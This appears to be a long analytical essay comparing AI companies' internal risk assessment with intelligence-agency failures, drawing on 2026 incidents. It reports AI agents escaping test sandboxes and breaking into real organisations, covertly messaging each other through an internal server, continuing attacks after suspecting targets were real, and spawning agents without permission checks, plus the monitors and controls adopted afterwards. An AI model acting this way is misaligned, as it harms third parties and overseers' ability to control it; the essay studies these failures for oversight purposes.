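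A useful analogy lets the assessor predict what will happen when they change the factor that supposedly matters. The assessor should write down the prediction before making the change, and choose a change that would have a different result if a rival explanation were true. Anthropic came close to doing this when it edited the records of its incidents and let the models continue from them.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that it took to be part of the exercise. If it was acting like a contractor who thinks the client has given permission, a sign that access was forbidden should change its behaviour, but proof that the company was real should not. When researchers replayed the episode unedited, the model went on acting against the target in 69 per cent of replays, and in 67 per cent when they added a record showing that the company was real. A notice forbidding access cut this to 23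 per cent, and nearly all of that activity was only reading pages or data. A direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. These results fit the contractor analogy, even though the model always conceded that it had no permission when researchers asked who had given it.

Mythos 5 was assumed to behave like someone who honestly believes they are taking part in a drill. Such a person should become less willing to continue as the signs that it is real get stronger. When the model was about to commit to its attack, stronger signs made it write that the target might be real about 88 per cent of the time, up from about 11 per cent, as the comparison would predict. Contrary to the comparison, it still took actions outside the test environment about 45 per cent of the time, as before.

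The drill analogy had some value, because a line stating explicitly that the system was live on the public internet stopped the model from uploading its malicious software by the original route. Even then, the model looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22 per cent of the replays.

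## Does what the company knows reach the people who judge the risk?

In the public cases from 2025 and 2026, risk assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI mostly lacked information because nobody in the company had it. Either no one had read the records that contained it, or the company had kept no usable record. Only one case, at OpenAI, looks much like the CIA's handling of two future 9/11 hijackers, when at least 50 people opened cables about the men's travel but nobody made sure the FBI knew.

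When the people who judge a risk lack information they need, the remedy depends on the cause. If another team has the information, the company should get the two teams talking. That won't help if neither team has looked for it, and it won't help much if the people who should pass on warnings have too many to read or decide not to report a problem they know about.

### A filter that was off for eleven months

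Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that check conversations with its models, to stop the models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It first released models with these safeguards in May 2025, but the classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and judge their answers, until April 2026. The Next Web, drawing on the August risk report, reported traffic of around 133 million exchanges from roughly 50,000 people, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations. Anthropic had relied on outside vendors to vet these people, and many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers the company worries about.

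A software flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Without logs, the traffic never reached reviewers. An assessor who checked the review system in February 2026 for dangerous conversations on these platforms would have found none, and might have been reassured.

Anthropic now says that its February risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It has also raised its assessment of the risk its models posed at that time from "very low" to "low".

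This failure is closer to the one in Iran than to 9/11. The US government collected little intelligence on Iranian politics because it thought the country was stable. Similarly, Anthropic had not thought of its contractors as a danger, so it did not check what was protecting the models from them. One engineer may have known what the flag did while another knew that contractors' traffic carried it, which would be small-scale stovepiping, but this is a guess.

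Anthropic later had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, go through everything people had typed on the platforms in those eleven months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful answers out of a model, and 62 came from neither. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

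The search is much weaker evidence about the red-teamers than about everyone else. Anthropic says that an attacker could probably have got in by taking a red-teaming job at one of the vendors, and their questions would have looked like any other red-teamer's. If one of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had come from a real attacker, a random sample of 30 would have had about an 8 per cent chance of including it.

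Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also concludes that it is more likely to have similar problems it doesn't know about, which seems right. thezvi would have expected mistakes at least as bad as those in the August report, and was more surprised that the company disclosed them.

Anthropic learned of another problem on the same platforms from an outside tip in April. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that gives a program direct access to the models. This access was possible for several weeks. For about two of those weeks it included Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable models, with no biological classifiers to block its answers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, so most of the delay was in finding out.

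### Test records that nobody read

Anthropic's models also broke into real companies during cybersecurity tests, and in this case the company did have records. According to the test instructions, the models had no internet access, but the test machines had been misconfigured and left connected. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, knew this until late July 2026. The first three incidents Anthropic found went back to April.

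By then the evidence had been in Anthropic's files for months. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked the same real company in four runs of one test, and each time it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real. Anyone who read those passages would have known something was wrong. But Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its test transcripts, after the tests were over.

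Anthropic looked for incidents in its own tests because a competitor had a similar accident. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, after about three months without looking, and found the three incidents the next day. Its explanation is that a test containing only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk". Nobody had checked the tests because they were believed to be safe.

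There was also some confusion over who was responsible. Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" with Irregular for the open connection, and says either company could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Each may have assumed the other was checking the connection, much as CIA officers and the FBI staff on loan to them each relied on the other to keep the FBI informed.

Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents soon, so it relied on AI agents to go through the transcripts in its first search. That search missed the fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Staff found it only while assembling files for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking.

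The August risk report came out before the people who wrote it had reviewed the transcripts of AISI's incident with Mythos 5. This wasn't stovepiping either, because AISI had made the incident public ten days earlier and Anthropic went ahead without that evidence. The report described the company's models as of 15 July, but that is a poor excuse, because Mythos 5 was one of them.

### A warning that stayed with one team

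The case most like 9/11 is the one that prompted Anthropic's search. OpenAI was training and testing agents that it meant to work separately, many of them without internet access. In May 2026, some of them found they could leave messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. OpenAI says in its technical report that around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the server as a message board, and also saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have.

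On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff who responded traced it to a cybersecurity test and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board and to get into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later the agents' heavy use crashed the server. On 5 July investigators found that someone had gained administrator control of it, and they fixed the weaknesses they knew about. But the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders in charge of the response.

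Testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day the agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and linked it to the break-in a day later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI staff had already revealed at Black Hat, a security conference, that the activity went back to May.

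So for about 40 days, one team at OpenAI had information that the people handling the July incident needed. If those people had known, they might still have restarted the tests, but they would have had a reason to ask how the agents were cooperating, as well as how the agents had got an administrator's password.

Stovepiping doesn't explain everything that went wrong. The staff who responded on 27 June knew about both the message board and the route into the network, and they let the test continue. They are more like the CIA officers who opened the cables about the hijackers and did not see why they mattered. OpenAI also failed to look for warning signs. It already had monitors that read its models' reasoning and used them on many training runs, but not on these tests. OpenAI calculates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitors would have alerted the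 security team more than a day before the break-in.

The early signs probably looked less alarming at the time than they do in hindsight. In one of the first messages, on 12 May, an agent only asked other agents to upload a missing file, which a busy engineer could easily have found more curious than dangerous. OpenAI's technical report says some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while its blog post of the same day says they "should have". "Should have" seems fair for late June, when staff could see agents moving through the network, but less fair for mid-May.

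### Noticing late and telling late

In two other cases, most complaints have been about how long the companies took to tell the people affected. A company can be slow to tell outsiders even if information moves freely inside it, so such a delay is not evidence of stovepiping.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on Australia's medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

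Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The breach happened early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September.

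Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, counts 54 days before OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach and another 30 before it told the Australian government. OpenAI had not looked for a breach during the first 54 days, much as Anthropic had not. That doesn't explain the other 30 days, because the security team knew by then. When OpenAI published its lessons from the Hugging Face incident on 26 August, it had known about the Medicare breach for two weeks and still had not told the government.

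It is hard to tell whether OpenAI decided to wait or was just slow. It sent its message to an address for tip-offs from the public, as Gibson (2026) also points out in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*. This looks more like carelessness than concealment, since a company that wanted to hide the breach could have sent nothing. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said it should have handled its response better.

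Information also moved slowly inside the Australian government. The email went unread for almost 36 hours, and Services Australia took until 15 September to confirm that the weakness was real. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email arrived. The government spent some of that time checking the claim, but the delay is still the part of the Medicare case that most resembles stovepiping.

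The other case began on 18 July. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026), Anthropic had asked its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. On one of those pages, a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled out a form indicating that it might have information about one of the killings. The police system marked the tip as spam.

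Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable. Anyone who had thought about the task beforehand could have foreseen that some random webpages would have forms and that real people would read what the model submitted, so the incident can be explained without any separation between teams. Anthropic's first search, in July, was for another accident like OpenAI's, so it covered only cybersecurity tests and could not have found the tip.

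| Incident | Time until the company noticed | Time until it then told those affected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models' break-ins during tests | About three months or more for the earliest of the first three | 3 days |
| OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face | 8 days | 1 day |
| Medicare portal | 54 days | About 30 days |
| Philadelphia tip | 81 days for both steps together | |

In every case where the two can be separated, companies took longer to notice an incident than to tell outsiders about it. The time to notice also matters more for risk assessment, because assessors can use a fact before outsiders hear about it. There is some tension between searching thoroughly and telling people quickly. Anthropic took no more than three days to tell the organisations its models had attacked, but its quick search had missed an incident. OpenAI conducted a far larger review, covering billions of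 runs, but was slower to tell Australia what it had found.

### More flags than people could check

Overload played a part at Anthropic, though mostly in training. Companies train models partly by giving them tasks and rewarding success, and a badly made task can reward cheating. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged such tasks, but a person had to check each flag. By the spring of 2026 the company was producing tasks faster than it could vet them. Reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, and those flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

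In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month and rebuilt the system. During that time it flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks and put them back only after fixing them. The CIA's bin Laden unit never had a chance to stop the cables for a month and catch up. Anthropic suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to its models' behaviour in the summer incidents, but it could not find a single root cause.

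In this case, the warnings reached the people who were supposed to act on them. Copying the same warnings to the risk assessors would have given the assessors more to read without making the warnings more accurate.

### What secrecy inside a company costs

AI companies have good reasons to keep secrets from their own staff. Anyone who stole a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) could run it without the company's safeguards. Competitors would also like to know how the company trained it. In 2026 Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data.

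Risk assessors rarely need a model's weights, so locking up the weights shouldn't hinder them much. They do need to know what the models did in tests and what went wrong in training. Training problems are harder to share, because training methods are also trade secrets. For example, Anthropic discovered that some of its training runs had accidentally used the models' written reasoning as training material. The company tries hard to avoid this, because it may teach a model to hide its real reasoning. An assessor who didn't know about the accident would trust the models' written reasoning too much.

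One check on the August report was a good test of whether such facts get through. Anthropic gave Claude access to its code, internal documents and staff messages on Slack, and asked whether the draft left out or misrepresented anything the company knew. Claude replied that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also pointed out that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that some of the company's tests had leaked into the training data, which makes a model's scores on those tests less informative.

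Anthropic called these criticisms fair and said they would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time. This suggests that the drafters knew something about the failures but gave them too little space. But Claude spent only 24 minutes on the review, so it may have missed things too.

None of the incidents in this section seems to have happened because a rule stopped one team from telling another. This is some evidence that secrecy is not the main problem, but the sample is biased. The companies found most of these incidents by searching old transcripts, which is a good way to find things nobody knew but would not reveal that one team knew about a danger and kept it to itself. To find that out, an investigator would have to ask who knew what and when, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face incident. Stovepiping may therefore be more common than a single clear case suggests.

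Anthropic's agreement with METR should allow a better test. It lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the four incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

### What the companies changed

Most of the changes since the summer are meant to help the companies notice problems sooner. Anthropic built a classifier that monitors its models during tests. If a model tries to break out of the test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company has also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other work its advanced agents do internally.

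Outside testers who use Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards now have to commit to a set of practices. They should confirm before every test that the environment is sealed, and monitor it continuously. They should also make sure the task can be solved, because agents often go out of bounds when it can't. Instead of telling the model that it has no internet access, the prompt should now tell it not to use the internet, an instruction that still applies if somebody has left the connection open.

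OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning whenever the model is trained or tested with tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face break-in. It has also written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. These rules address the failure of late May more directly than anything else either company has announced.

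For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, the on-call staff on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the test continue, rather than a reason to stop it. The rule will help only if the system rates the right alerts as severe. If too many severe alerts are false, staff may start dismissing them quickly, as some of Anthropic's reviewers did.

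Anthropic also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, its October account of the Philadelphia tip and similar incidents. Unlike most of the other changes, this can work even if nobody notices what a model is trying to do.

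## Can assessors say what their employer does not want to hear?

Anthropic's assessors have published findings that embarrassed the company, and no public account describes a manager ordering them to change a finding. The clearest limit on them is that they rate the danger of the models Anthropic already has, and mostly leave it to the company's leaders to judge whether it is building new ones too fast.

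People use "politicisation" for several different problems. A boss may order analysts to change a finding. Analysts may soften a finding themselves because they know which answer would be welcome. Or a rule may keep the employer's own conduct out of the assessment. Self-censorship may leave no trace, whereas orders have witnesses and rules are usually in writing.

### Iraq: no orders, but little welcome for doubt

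Two American inquiries asked whether political pressure explained the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee reported finding no evidence that officials had tried to make analysts change their judgments about the weapons. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb agreed in March 2005, but added that the analysts' working environment had not encouraged scepticism. Some Democrats on the Senate committee were less reassured, noting that the CIA's ombudsman had described the administration's "hammering" on Iraq as harder than any in 32 years at the agency.

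Jervis also doubts that pressure caused the main error. Officials pushed hardest on a supposed link between Saddam Hussein and al-Qaeda, which the CIA largely continued to doubt. But everyone could see that a war was coming, and Jervis thinks this political climate made analysts more certain about the weapons than the evidence allowed and gave them little reason to re-examine it.

An email from February 2003 shows how such a climate can work. Much of the case that Iraq had mobile weapons laboratories came from a defector code-named Curveball, and the one American intelligence official who had met him doubted him. The day before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim to the United Nations, a CIA manager wrote back to the official that the war would happen whatever Curveball had said, and that "the Powers That Be" probably weren't terribly interested in whether he knew what he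 was talking about. The manager added that they owed somebody a sentence or two of warning. The manager did not order the official to suppress the doubts, but made it clear that they would count for little.

The Silberman-Robb commission also found that analysts who pressed for a reassessment after the invasion had to leave their unit. Their colleagues would probably have learned from this not to press for one themselves, even without an order.

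The commission had no authority to examine how policymakers had used the intelligence, and the Senate committee left that subject for a later report. The best-known findings on politicisation of the Iraq intelligence therefore come from inquiries that left out much of what the politicians did.

### What the August report leaves out

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has similar limits. Its misalignment section covers only models that existed on 15 July, though it considers how they might corrupt later ones. The section also excludes a model's honest mistakes and sloppy work. thezvi objects that most of the harm in the events leading up to the Hugging Face break-in was incidental but still counts as misalignment in a high-stakes setting.

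These limits mostly favour the company, though each has an innocent explanation. A 186-page report cannot cover everything, and a forecast about models that nobody has built would be partly guesswork. But a reader who sees a rating of "low" for all three threat models may still not know whether the next model will be safe, which anyone deciding whether to train it needs to know.

According to thezvi, Anthropic's report describes several ways the company speeds up other AI developers. Rivals train their models on Claude's answers without permission and use Claude in their own research. Anthropic's methods spread, and its success attracts investment to the field. thezvi adds that competitors, OpenAI in particular, push harder when they are behind. So the assessors can describe this effect, but the company rates only its three threat models, and this is not one of them.

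The report then lists the benefits of Anthropic staying at the frontier. The company held back its model Mythos Preview, kept to its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, supported some state safety laws, and published a lot about its models and their risks. Anthropic concludes that continuing to develop AI passes a cost-benefit test. "They would think that," thezvi comments, while granting that several of the benefits are real.

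Most of these benefits depend on what rivals would do if Anthropic slowed down, and no one can check that by experiment. It would help to know what evidence would have changed the test's result. If the company can't name any, readers can learn about its strategy from the conclusion but very little about the risk.

### May assessors judge the pace?

The CIA's analysts on Iran did not comment on American policy, and so did not notice that the policy was restraining the Shah. A similar habit would do more damage in an AI company. Washington was only one influence on the Shah, but Anthropic builds the models it assesses, and how fast it builds them affects how much time it has to find their faults.

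There is still a reasonable case for keeping assessors out of the decision. Nordqvist (2026) notes in *AI safety warnings put the pace of development under scrutiny* that researchers who agree about the risks can disagree about whether to keep building, because the answer also depends on the expected benefits and on whether slowing one laboratory would slow the industry. Risk assessors have no special knowledge of how OpenAI would respond to a slowdown. If assessors campaigned for one, their leaders might start to see every rating as part of the campaign.

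But assessors could estimate how much a three-month wait would lower the risk, without recommending that the company wait. thezvi asks for a similar projection of where future models will be dangerous and whether the protections are on track to be ready.

For now, outsiders make most of the public argument about the pace of AI development. The day before Anthropic sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a statement whose signatories say the company warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". The signatories can speak freely, but they have not seen most of the evidence that the company's assessors have.

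### Shares, rivals and a weaker promise

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market, 19 November, and closer to $1 trillion nine days later. Like most similar technology companies, Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares. An employee's shares worth $1 million at that first close would have fallen to about $570,000. Nobody has shown that a risk rating moved the price, but an assessor considering a rating of "medium" could reasonably wonder whether it would lower the value of their own shares.

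Money can also favour candour, because a catastrophe caused by Claude could make the shares worthless and employees who are already rich can afford to resign. But an alarming report could cost the assessor and everyone in the office money at once, while the catastrophe might never come. Vendrov (2026), in *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, recalls a "fear-greed complex that paralyzed me" at the company three years earlier. The title suggests Vendrov holds no grudge, but one person's memory of being paralysed doesn't show that any finding changed.

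Anthropic warned investors that its models might develop too quickly for adequate safety measures. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors in the company's 335-page filing. This is only modest evidence of candour, because the law requires companies to disclose such risks, and disclosure helps protect them if investors later sue.

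Competition also limits the time for assessment, and assessors who ask for more know that rivals may use the delay to get ahead. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers days to evaluate new models, down from months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient. According to thezvi, Anthropic's review before a model's first internal use is much shorter than its review before release and consists mostly of discussions among key staff. In August 2026, when OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra, Axios quoted a commentator who thought that Anthropic would probably be first to artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people in every area) if it alone did not slow down.

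In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures (Shapero, 2026). The company argued that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist of a research group critical of the industry, says in the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself.

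The change may have made it easier for assessors to be honest. Under the old promise, a bad enough finding would have obliged the company to stop, so everyone had a strong reason to avoid one. Under the new policy, a bad finding is less disruptive to the company but also less likely to change what it does, which matters when judging the ratings that Anthropic later raised.

### The letter to Congress

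On 24 August 2026 Anthropic answered a letter from members of Congress about its models' break-ins during security tests. It said that misconfigured test machines explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did. The misconfiguration explains how the models got out, but not why Mythos 5 carried on after working out that its attack might be real.

Ten days before the letter, Anthropic had cited recent cybersecurity incidents in its risk report as a reason for raising its rating of misalignment risk. A week after the letter, it described its own incidents partly as motivated reasoning, and it later walked the letter back. The letter is therefore better evidence that the company slanted its account for an outside audience than that its assessors did. The risk report was more candid than the letter, although it came out first.

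The office of Greg Casar, the congressman who led the request, replied on 2 September that Anthropic had not fully answered whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of such an incident. The office also asked again whether anyone had noticed unusual activity in the tests before 23 July. The answers could help show whether somebody raised a concern and gave up, and only the company and its contractor can provide them.

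### Why two researchers left

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026. In a public letter, Sharma wrote that it was hard to let values govern actions and that people at the company constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. Sharma made the same complaint about society at large and gave no example of anyone changing a finding.

Jacob Coxon, another Anthropic researcher, quit in September, warning that the company was reckless to continue developing advanced AI. In a television interview that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, insisted that Coxon's concerns were not primarily about Anthropic. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) reports that Coxon rejected this almost immediately.

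Coxon complained about pace, which the risk report does not rate. That fits the idea that staff who want to challenge the pace have to do it outside the formal assessment, though Coxon may also have argued the point internally for months.

Two resignations from a company of more than 5,000 people are weak evidence of how common such views are. Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. People who have left may be freer to speak, but they are also more likely to have been unhappy. Anthropic says it remains true to its vision of putting safety at the centre.

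### Unwelcome findings that came out anyway

What the assessors published is the best evidence against heavy self-censorship. In April 2026 Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models", and said it would have to speed up its work on protections to keep risks low. In August it raised the misalignment rating to "low", although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". An assessor trying to please the company could easily have used those arguments to justify leaving the rating unchanged.

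Anthropic also disclosed failures that thezvi thinks it didn't have to reveal. The August report estimates that the company accidentally trained on its models' written reasoning in 0.2 per cent of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.1 per cent for Mythos Preview and 2.7 per cent for Mythos 5. In another case, an employee whose AI use was unmonitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents without the usual permission checks, and staff noticed only because it deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident.

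Internal critics have also had some freedom to speak. Bowman and colleagues published their pilot report in October 2025 with a signed review by their colleagues Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger. Anthropic also asked its internal Stress-Testing Team whether the redactions were appropriate.

These disclosures would be more reassuring if outsiders knew what the company had left out. thezvi thinks better of Anthropic for making them, but only assuming it isn't silently omitting the worst, and notes that Claude's review of the report mentions a fully redacted item that might be worse than those disclosed.

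Anthropic announced a more costly step on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The announcement came eleven days after the share sale, when investors had most reason to want good news. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, partly because smaller-scale research continues. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and it is not clear whether the assessors had asked for it.

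### Amodei's reply to Nathan Calvin

In October 2026 the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed nine things Anthropic had done that seemed at odds with its stated concern for safety. They included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, the weaker scaling policy, the letter to Congress, and a draft federal bill that would have overridden much of state AI law. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list and summarises Amodei's public answer.

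Amodei treated the computing deals and research spending as ordinary business and defended the new scaling policy as necessary for flexibility. He agreed that the letter, the draft bill and a company comment that "you can't do safety from second place" could have been handled better. He answered Calvin's list with his own list of decisions that had lost Anthropic money or political goodwill, including strict biological filters, the delay of Mythos, refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies, and early support for SB 53, California's law on advanced AI.

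The costs are Amodei's best argument, because a company that cared only about its image could have found cheaper gestures. But Calvin was mostly asking whether Anthropic's conduct fits its warnings, and a list of good deeds doesn't settle that. Amodei also argued that Anthropic can raise industry standards far more effectively from the frontier, and he may be right. The risk report's account of benefits reaches the same conclusion, and Amodei is one of the two people who decide whether the report is adequate. An assessor who concluded that Anthropic should fall behind would be telling the chief executive that his long-held strategy is wrong.

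### What protects an assessor who disagrees

American intelligence analysts have some legal protection. The 2004 act that reorganised the agencies requires the director of national intelligence to make someone responsible for keeping analysis objective and independent of political considerations. It also requires an official analysts can complain to about politicisation. The CIA has had an ombudsman for such complaints since 1992.

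These protections have not stopped leaders from removing officials. In May 2025 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, dismissed the two heads of the National Intelligence Council, which produces the estimates. Weeks earlier, the council had contradicted the White House by judging that Venezuela's government probably was not directing a criminal gang, Tren de Aragua. Gabbard's office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence. Both sides can appeal to a legal standard, but it does not protect officials whom the director can dismiss.

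Company assessors have no equivalent standard of objectivity. SB 53, in force since January 2026, does protect employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting to California's attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns.

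SB 53 would help an assessor who found that the company was hiding a dangerous model. It would do much less for one who thought a "low" rating should be "medium", because that is a disagreement about judgment and not a specific danger. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, as an optimistic rating usually would be.

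Assessors also depend on their employer. In the 2024 version of its scaling policy, Anthropic promised to let staff report breaches anonymously and to avoid non-disparagement agreements that would discourage them from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI's record shows why such promises matter. Until 2024, it had departing staff sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. It dropped these agreements only after the press reported them.

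Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could in principle back a dissenting assessor. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a former employee's opinion that the Trust has no "meaningful power" and another critic's point that it has no say over daily decisions. The Trust does help choose the board, but that process is too slow to help an assessor who is arguing over one word in a draft.

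### What a published rating cannot show

An assessor who considers writing "medium" but decides against it leaves no record for an outsider to find. Anthropic publishes the final rating, but not earlier drafts or the ratings each assessor would have given alone. Devlin and Jervis could see how little the Iran estimate had changed because they could compare the July and September versions.

The closest thing to a sign of softening is Claude's comment that one section of the August draft was more reassuring than the full record supported. Anthropic agreed but cited a lack of time. The team might well have left the section as it was because it was rushed, or because it preferred the reassuring version.

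Interviews would reveal more than documents, particularly if assessors could speak without their managers present. Even then, some might not know whether their employer's wishes had influenced them. The analysts who worked on Iraq told the Senate committee that nobody had made them change their conclusions. They were probably sincere, but people can lean towards a welcome answer without noticing.

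## Which remedies have evidence behind them, and would they work in an AI company?

Of the remedies intelligence services have tried, making numerical forecasts and scoring them afterwards has the best evidence behind it. Listing rival explanations has done poorly in trials, official dissenters have a mixed record, and nobody knows how much the American reorganisation of 2004 helped. AI companies have put more effort into outside review than into any of these. Outside review has caught errors, but the companies still decide how much of the evidence the public sees.

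### Listing the rival explanations

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, thought analysts tend to settle on the first explanation that looks good enough and then collect support for it. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) he proposed the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst writes every reasonable explanation across the top of a table and every piece of evidence down the side, then marks whether each item fits each explanation. The best explanation is the one with the least evidence against it. Support counts for less because the same evidence can support several explanations.

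The method would suit the dispute over why Anthropic's newer models behaved better in tests than Mythos 5. The evidence in this table is invented.

| Evidence | Training improved the model | The model recognises tests | The model has lost the skill to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| It passes the alignment tests | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| It behaves worse when a test looks like ordinary work | Against | Fits | Against |
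| It can still hack a system when it has permission | Fits | Fits | Against |
| It rarely writes that it is in a test | Fits | Against | Fits |

The top row fits all three explanations, so the passed tests can't distinguish between them. An assessor who relied on those tests might have missed this without the table.

The first two explanations tie with one mark against each, and the third has two, but the marks are not equally strong. A model could easily recognise a test without writing that it had, while a model that had improved should not behave much worse in disguised tests. Suppose the evidence in the second row is ten times as likely if the model recognises tests as if training improved it, and the evidence in the last row is twice as likely if training improved it as if it recognises tests. If the two rows are independent, an assessor who began with no preference should favour test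 recognition by five to one. Heuer told analysts to weigh the evidence and not to let the table decide for them, but his table gives them no way to calculate the result.

David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested the method on 50 intelligence analysts in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018). One group had recently trained in the method and used it, while the other worked however they liked. Both judged which of four invented tribes a person belonged to, using statistics from which the correct probabilities could be calculated. The trained group was better at telling which information was useful, but the untrained group's answers were slightly more accurate. In a 2020 follow-up, Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin again found no gain in accuracy, and the method made people's probabilities less consistent with one another.

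An earlier experiment by Paul Lehner and colleagues (2008) had more favourable results. The method reduced people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believed, but only among those with no professional experience of analysis. The trials also gave participants the list of explanations, so they didn't test whether the method helps people think of one that nobody had considered. That may be where it helps most, though nobody has shown that it does.

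Mandel and his colleagues got much better results by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent and then averaging them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61 per cent. An AI company could easily do the same if each assessor wrote down probabilities before the group met. Anthropic rates its risks in words like "low", so it would need to assign numbers first.

### Official dissenters

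Before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike Israel's airfields, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Its officers called this belief "the Concept". After an inquiry criticised this reasoning, military intelligence set up a small review unit to argue against the agency's own assessments. Israelis call the unit *ipcha mistabra*, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely".

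Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the research division in Israeli military intelligence, described the unit in a 2007 Brookings Institution paper. Few official dissenters have been better placed than its officers, who were experienced and had their colleagues' respect. They wrote papers on dangers the rest of the service thought unlikely, and could send them straight to the head of military intelligence and the country's main decision-makers.

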